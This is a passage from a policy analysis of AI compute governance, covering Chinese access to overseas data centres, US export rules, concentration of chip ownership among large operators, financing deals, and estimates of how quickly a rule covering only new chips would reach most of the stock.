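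If a Chinese company rented the Batam data center, three governments could each regulate part of the arrangement. The United States could order Oracle to report the tenant or stop serving it. Indonesia could send inspectors into the building. China could require the tenant's parent company to declare what it was training.

The US rule of November 2026 on remote access gives Washington another means of controlling such sites, since its limit on unlicensed computing for Chinese companies is less than 1 per cent of Batam's capacity. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies based on the customer's ultimate parent, so using a subsidiary in Singapore would not avoid it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies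 are exempt from this licensing requirement if they file monthly reports, which could give Commerce a partial register of new chips at American-owned sites in the five countries.

The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. This could matter a lot for ByteDance, because a regulator would have to determine whether the company was using its rented GPUs to recommend videos or to train a language model.

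The United States would find the DayOne site at Nusajaya, Malaysia, harder to deal with. The site had more than three times Horinger's capacity in June, and Epoch AI could not identify its owner or its user. The United States could require an American owner to answer questions. If the owner is Chinese, it could block future chip shipments, but only Malaysia could easily inspect the chips already there. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-centre capacity that Chinese hyperscalers lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW, not counting the chips they rent from Western clouds.

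Nvidia has imposed limits too. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners face a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers. That would still leave room for a lot of Chinese use.

| Chips in Chinese use | Estimate | Who could place duties on the holder or user |
|---|---|---|
| Legally bought by Chinese companies | A little over 1 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 | China |
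| Smuggled into mainland China | 660,000 H100e through 2025 | China, if it could find them |
| Rented abroad | About 1 million H100e in 2026, very uncertain | The United States, the host country and China |

### Rules by the United States and its allies alone

The simplest arrangement would leave China out. The United States would regulate American owners, its allies would regulate theirs, and export controls would limit what Chinese companies could buy or rent. This could cover most of the world's AI chips if they are counted by location, since Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China.

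Export controls limit how large Chinese clusters can become. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But the controls don't make Chinese companies report their training runs. A strict rental rule could reduce what Washington knows, because if a Chinese developer moved its work from Batam to Horinger, Huawei would hold the records instead of an American company. China is short of chips, so some of that work would not happen, but the rest would be harder for Washington to see.

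Washington could instead sell China more chips and attach reporting conditions, as it did in the Gulf. But *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so the sale would provide about three times the computing power that Chinese companies had legally bought by the end of 2025. China could then build some of the world's largest AI data centres, which would narrow the gap in site size that makes a list without China tolerable.

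### Parallel rules in each country

Each government could regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty. China would probably find this easier than the United States. State-owned companies already hold much of China's data-centre capacity, and *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for a national network that would run on 80 per cent Chinese-made chips. Local officials also keep useful records. One of Epoch AI's clues about Horinger was a government announcement that a building had completed its acceptance filing.

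Parallel rules would work especially well for rented clusters. The US could require Oracle to name its large tenants, and China could require ByteDance to name its foreign suppliers. If the two governments compared these disclosures, they could find clusters that one company had left out.

The two governments would have to be willing to share them, though, and otherwise neither could tell whether the other was enforcing its rules. Beijing might exempt a military cluster or a favoured company, which would give American developers a strong argument for exemptions of their own.

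### A verified agreement

An agreement with inspections would deal with the problem of trust, and it need not go as far as the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. The two countries could start by declaring their largest sites and letting inspectors count the chips.

Satellite images could be used to check parts of such a declaration. A government could hardly hide the buildings at Horinger, and the cooling equipment gives a fair estimate of their power. The number and type of chips are much less certain. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger differ by 105,000 H100e, more than four times the number needed to repeat Grok 4's training in a year. If China declared 60,000 H100e there, satellite images could not disprove it.

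Smuggled chips are a more awkward problem, because a Chinese company that declared them would be admitting that it had obtained them in breach of US export controls, and might expose its suppliers to prosecution. As part of an agreement, the United States would probably need to promise not to use declarations as evidence. It would be hard to persuade Congress to accept this, but it might be the only way to get an honest count.

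Talks between the United States and China have so far produced nothing on coverage. In September 2026 the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. None of these results requires anyone to declare chips or open data centres to inspectors, but the new dialogue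 could take up the subject.

### What a list without China would cover

Leaving China out makes very little difference to a count of the largest sites. In Epoch AI's June figures, Zhangbei had about 2 per cent of the capacity at sites above 100,000 H100e, and the later estimate puts it below that threshold. Horinger may soon pass the threshold, since Epoch AI expects a fourth building to bring the campus to 104,000 H100e in late December.

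Horinger is nevertheless large enough for serious training. If its chips ran at 34 per cent of their peak speed, it could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about 106 days and a run of 10^26 operations in three weeks. Wuhu could complete the 10^26 run in about a month. Huawei's chips may well be less efficient than that in practice, but Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of its 2026 models, so smaller sites do not rule out very capable Chinese models.

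Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier and cite GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models with open weights. Anyone can download such models, so the effects of training that no American rule covers extend beyond China.

Governing a few dozen operators outside China would therefore cover nearly all the capacity at the largest known sites, but not all frontier training. Because China's sites are smaller, regulators elsewhere have some time if they are concerned only with the very largest runs. If they are concerned with any model above a fixed level of ability, a cluster the size of Horinger may already be large enough to train one, and only the Chinese government can regulate it.

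## How long the concentration is likely to last

A rule on a few dozen operators might take a year or two to draft and pass, and longer to take full effect. By then other companies may own many of the chips. The largest sites will probably still belong to a handful of companies in early 2028, because most of them are already under construction. Clusters just big enough to train a model as good as today's are likely to spread much sooner, since they get cheaper every year.

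### How fast the largest sites are growing

In August 2024 the largest AI site known to Epoch AI was a Google campus in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100e. Colossus 2 had 1.475 million at the end of November 2026. The size of the largest known site has doubled about every seven months, and SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record.

The seven-month doubling time is approximate because it is based on only ten estimates. Varying the sizes and opening dates within their likely errors gives growth of 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. Colossus 2 fits the central estimate well, though. The trend starts at 93,000 H100e in August 2024 and reaches about 1.4 million by the end of November 2026.

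Few companies can pay for sites like these. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and power connections. At that price, Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion. Even a site with 100,000 H100e, which needs about 83 MW if it uses the newest chips, would cost about $3.2 billion.

Construction time also protects the present owners. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a newcomer that started building today would open its site around the end of 2028. The table lists the sites that Epoch AI projected in June 2026 would reach at least 1.4 million H100e by April 2028.

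| Site | Chip owner | Projected H100e | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million | January 2028 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Probably Meta | 3.5 million | November 2027 |
| Goodnight | Google | 2.0 million | October 2027 |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | 2.0 million | January 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1.7 million | March 2028 |
| Crusoe's Abilene expansion | Microsoft | 1.5 million | November 2027 |
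| Fort Wayne | Google | 1.4 million | April 2028 |

G42 is the only one that does not already own a site of more than 100,000 H100e. The same data list the Japanese investor SoftBank as the chip owner at two other Stargate sites, both still empty this spring, so G42 and SoftBank might both join the list of large owners in two years.

Projections like these often slip. In June, QTS Cedar Rapids was forecast to reach almost 1 million H100e by mid-November, but at the end of November it was not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had only 769,000. However, delays of a few months would not change who owns the sites.

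Growth in the size of the largest site will probably slow during 2028. If the record for computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, the largest site would have about 17 million H100e by the end of that year. Stargate New Mexico, one of the biggest known projects, should have 5.1 million. Staying on trend would also be very expensive. The record for power has doubled every ten months, and at that rate the largest site would use between 6 and 7 GW in two years and cost about $250 billion, roughly a quarter of what the entire industry is spending on AI this year.

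In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five hyperscalers, the largest buyers, would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow to keep building, but if they slow down, smaller companies will have a chance to catch up.

### Anthropic and OpenAI's growing share

The use of AI chips is becoming more concentrated too. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled that year, while the world's stock tripled.

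You works through a simple illustration. Suppose the two companies have a 20 per cent share and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

That gives about 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five, which You rounds to 80 per cent. The share cannot pass 100 per cent, so the two companies would eventually have to slow to the growth rate of the whole industry. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

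Newer figures suggest a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Spending is an imperfect guide to computing power. But if world capacity kept growing at that rate and the two companies' combined computing power grew 3.5-fold a year, their share of the total would rise by about a third annually. If their computing power grew only threefold a year, their share would take almost five years to double.

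A rule on users would therefore become more effective over time without covering more companies. Whether a rule on owners would also do so depends on who buys the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says both companies are reportedly interested in owning chips. If they buy on a large scale, a fall in the hyperscalers' share will be weak evidence that ownership is spreading out until someone checks which companies gained share.

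### New legal owners for the same users

Lenders are also creating new chip owners. AI XPV Platform, which owns the chips in the Fluidstack buildings at Lake Mariner, is a special-purpose company, one that exists for a particular deal. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors led by funds under the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to the company, which uses the money to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the investors from the rent. If Anthropic's order from Broadcom goes through this company, Anthropic will lease those TPUs instead of owning them.

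Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to support more than 20 GW of such deals through 2028, with OpenAI among the customers. If each gigawatt had its own special-purpose company, a register would gain about 20 legal owners, even if two or three developers used all the chips. Counting owners would greatly exaggerate how far control had spread, unless the register also listed the developers using the chips.

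These deals weaken the argument that only the richest companies can build at this scale. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, but companies that profit when it expands helped it. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google backs the rent on the buildings. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, compared with 8.5 per cent for the unguaranteed part, partly because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. A start-up without a large customer or a rich supplier would probably pay more or fail to borrow at all.

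Government-backed projects like those of the Gulf companies add owners more directly, and so do the few former bitcoin miners that buy their own chips. Most of these owners are large and easy to find.

### The falling cost of a given model

Cheaper training is the strongest force for dispersal. Each year it lets more of the existing chip owners train a capable model, even if no chips change hands.

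A 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 19,000 H100e and 16 MW. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the equipment and buildings cost roughly $600 million. AI chips give about 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's latest estimate. Better methods also keep reducing the computation needed, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

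Even at the low end of that range, the cluster for an equally capable model would cost about $600 million ÷ (1.49 × 3)^2, or $30 million, after two years. Thousands of companies and universities could afford that, and renting the chips for 90 days would cost much less.

Meanwhile, the cost of training the most capable model of the day has been rising about 3.5-fold a year, or twelvefold over two years. So the number of companies that can afford to train the most capable models may stay small, even as the number that can match the best models of 2026 grows very fast.

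Finished models spread even faster than the means to train them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the cyber skills that the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. The comparison covers only cyber skills. The model's developer may have needed a large cluster to train it, but other people can use it without one.

### Training across several sites

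Developers who run out of power at one site can connect several. One company could link its own sites, or many owners could pool their chips, and these would affect a list of operators very differently.

If Google links seven of its campuses, it still owns every chip. A rule based on Google's total would therefore cover the combined cluster, which a rule based on the size of each site might miss. Epoch AI considers such links uncommon so far, though companies have shown that they work below frontier scale.

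Linking data centres on a much larger scale appears feasible. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes an example from Sevilla and Troynikov (2025) in which 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable connects 23 large data centres with 10 GW of power in total. At about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, it would cost around $300 billion. Only a few companies could build it, so this kind of distributed training would help the largest owners get past the limits of local power grids and might make ownership more concentrated.

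Pooling by many owners would be a much greater problem for targeted coverage. Rahman warns that progress in distributed training could weaken rules that depend on finding large clusters, and recommends stronger chip tracking and whistleblower protection, among other safeguards. Lawful pooling also has commercial obstacles, because the partners have to agree on who pays, who keeps the model and how much each must reveal to the others. A developer that can rent one large cluster avoids these negotiations.

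Regulators could deal with linked sites by asking each operator which other sites work on the same job and who owns them. The answers would also show early whether separate owners were starting to cooperate on frontier training.

### A rule that applies only to new chips

A government might apply a rule only to chips sold after a certain date, especially if the rule relied on a device that the manufacturer has to build in. Coverage would start at zero and rise as operators added new chips to their existing ones.

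Call the present stock 1 and suppose it grows g-fold a year. After t years the stock is g^t, of which g^t − 1 is new. If covered operators buy a share s of the new chips, and nobody retires any old ones, then:

coverage after t years = s × (g^t − 1) ÷ g^t = s × (1 − 1 ÷ g^t)

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers had 71 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, and that the world's computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The largest site has, by coincidence, grown at the same rate. With s = 0.71 and g = 3.3, coverage is 49 per cent after one year and 64 per cent after two, and it can never exceed 71 per cent.

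Strictly, s should be the hyperscalers' share of new purchases, not of the stock. Their share of the stock had been rising, so they must have been buying slightly more than 71 per cent of new chips. The difference is small, and purchases may have shifted since.

The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. Except where it says otherwise, s is 0.71 and g is 3.3.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
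|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 49% | 64% | 69% |
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 43% | 60% | 66% |
| Stock grows 1.5-fold a year | 24% | 39% | 50% |
| Hyperscalers' share of purchases falls from 71% to 60%, then 50% | 49% | 57% | 52% |
| A longer list of operators buys 85% | 59% | 77% | 83% |
| Inspectors also cover half of the hyperscalers' installed chips | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Inspectors also cover all of the hyperscalers' installed chips | 71% | 71% | 71% |

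Growth could realistically slow. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if this continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The delay is fairly modest at that rate. It would become serious only if the boom ended, because old chips would then remain a large part of the total.

A fall in the hyperscalers' share of new chips could do more lasting damage to coverage. If they bought 71 per cent in the first year, 60 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third, coverage would peak at about 57 per cent and then decline. The regulator could prevent this by adding large new buyers to the list every year, provided there were not too many.

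Inspecting installed chips helps most at the start, because today's chips become a smaller share of the stock as it grows. With g = 3.3, they would be 30 per cent of the stock after one year but only 3 per cent after three. Inspecting all the hyperscalers' installed chips would bring coverage to 71 per cent immediately. Including those chips adds a term to the formula, c ÷ g^t, where c is the share of today's stock that inspectors cover.

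Retirements would slightly speed up the shift to new chips. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's chips probably last three to six years, so many of today's would still be running by the time new ones made up the great majority.

The timeline starts only when covered chips begin to ship, and Ansari estimates that developing built-in devices would first take 18 months to four years. If development took two years, a government that acted today would not reach 64 per cent until the end of 2030.

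Percentages alone also don't show how many chips remain outside the rule. If the stock started at 20 million H100e and grew 3.3-fold a year, it would reach 218 million after two years. Coverage of 64 per cent would then leave about 77 million uncovered, almost four times the entire starting stock. Many of these chips would belong to the hyperscalers or other large companies, but a supporter of broad coverage would see little progress in that total.

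The formula is probably too pessimistic about the largest runs, because developers tend to put the newest chips in the newest and largest sites. A rule on new chips would still leave important gaps, such as Abilene's 1 million H100e, which it would not cover until Oracle replaced them.

### The "Closing Window" argument

Barnett thinks governments should worry about dispersal now, even if they have no plans to restrict AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the treaty with a limit of 16 chips. He describes 15 developments, from chip smuggling to public dependence on AI, that could make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI later.

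Like Sastry and colleagues, he would act before a model is trained, because a finished model can run on only a few chips. He adds that once a dangerous model exists, its developer could not prove to a rival government that every copy had been deleted. He therefore wants governments to be able to stop the training of any "catastrophically dangerous" model, meaning one that could cause catastrophic harm itself, greatly help to develop another that could, or do either after modification.

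To prevent such training, governments would have to know where the chips are. Barnett accepts that concentration currently makes tracking much easier, but he expects the number of chips outside the large data centres to keep rising. Like Scher and colleagues, he worries about the absolute number of untracked chips, whatever their share of the total. He thinks the spread of chips may be effectively irreversible once it is wide.

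Some arithmetic supports his concern. The owners that Epoch AI could not list held 16 per cent of the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 3.2 million. If the total grew to 50 million and their share fell to 12 per cent, they would hold 6 million. Ownership would look more concentrated even though the computing power outside the largest companies had almost doubled.

Barnett would limit small buyers' direct chip purchases and offer them cloud access instead. He also wants governments to track existing chips, require location verification for the next generation, and keep chip factories in a few places. He describes the cost of his proposals as relatively small.

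It is fair to question that for the sales limits. They would make other countries more dependent on American cloud companies, and Gomes already considers that dependence too great. They would also burden hospitals in much the same way as the treaty's rule on small clusters.

The limits may not be necessary either. For Barnett, a small company's chip is a problem mainly if nobody can find it. Chipmakers could register the first buyer at the time of sale, and owners could report resales. If location checks also worked, a government could let small buyers keep their chips and still know roughly where they were. Neither registration nor a ban on small legal sales would stop a determined smuggler.

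Better training methods might also close Barnett's window before chip sales do. If the computation needed for the same ability fell threefold a year, a run that takes 19,000 H100e today would need about 2,100 after two years. If it fell sixtyfold a year, the run would need about five, and no plausible limit on chip sales would help. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse. Like Scher and colleagues, he expects governments would also have to restrict some AI research.

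Barnett admits that nobody knows how much dispersal would be too much, and concludes that governments should act early. His argument is persuasive for light precautions, such as a register of large orders, which would still be useful if AI turned out to be less dangerous than he fears. It is weaker for burdensome ones, because the same uncertainty could justify almost any restriction. He also concedes that his measures are less useful to governments that would accept much less certainty, for instance because they rely mainly on legal liability or on companies' own reports.

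### Signs that ownership is spreading

A regulator could use mostly existing figures to watch for dispersal. The warning signs below are rough judgements, since no one has established a safe level for any of them.

| Figure | Latest estimate | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers' share of chips sold | 71%, end of 2025 | A fall of several points in a year, with the gains going to many small buyers |
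| Owners that hold 90% of capacity at sites above 100,000 H100e | 6, June 2026 | More than about 15 |
| Chips belonging to owners that Epoch AI cannot list | 3.2 million H100e, end of 2025 | Growth faster than that of the world's stock |
| Time for the largest site to double | 7 months, June 2026 | More than a year, while medium-sized sites keep growing |
| Lag between open-weight and closed models in cyber skills | 6–7 months, October 2026 | Three months or less |

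Two other events would deserve attention. A leading developer could train a model on linked chips from several unrelated owners, or a large second-hand market in AI chips could develop, which might scatter a big operator's old clusters among hundreds of buyers. There is little sign of a chip glut at present. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 per cent this year.

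Chip orders would probably be the earliest sign that ownership was spreading, because buyers have to order chips months before a site opens. Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD could report each quarter how much computing power they had sold in orders too small for a frontier run, and to how many final buyers. If these small sales grew faster than sales to large operators for a year, a regulator would have good reason to add operators to the list or start registering smaller owners, while most of the new chips were still easy to trace.
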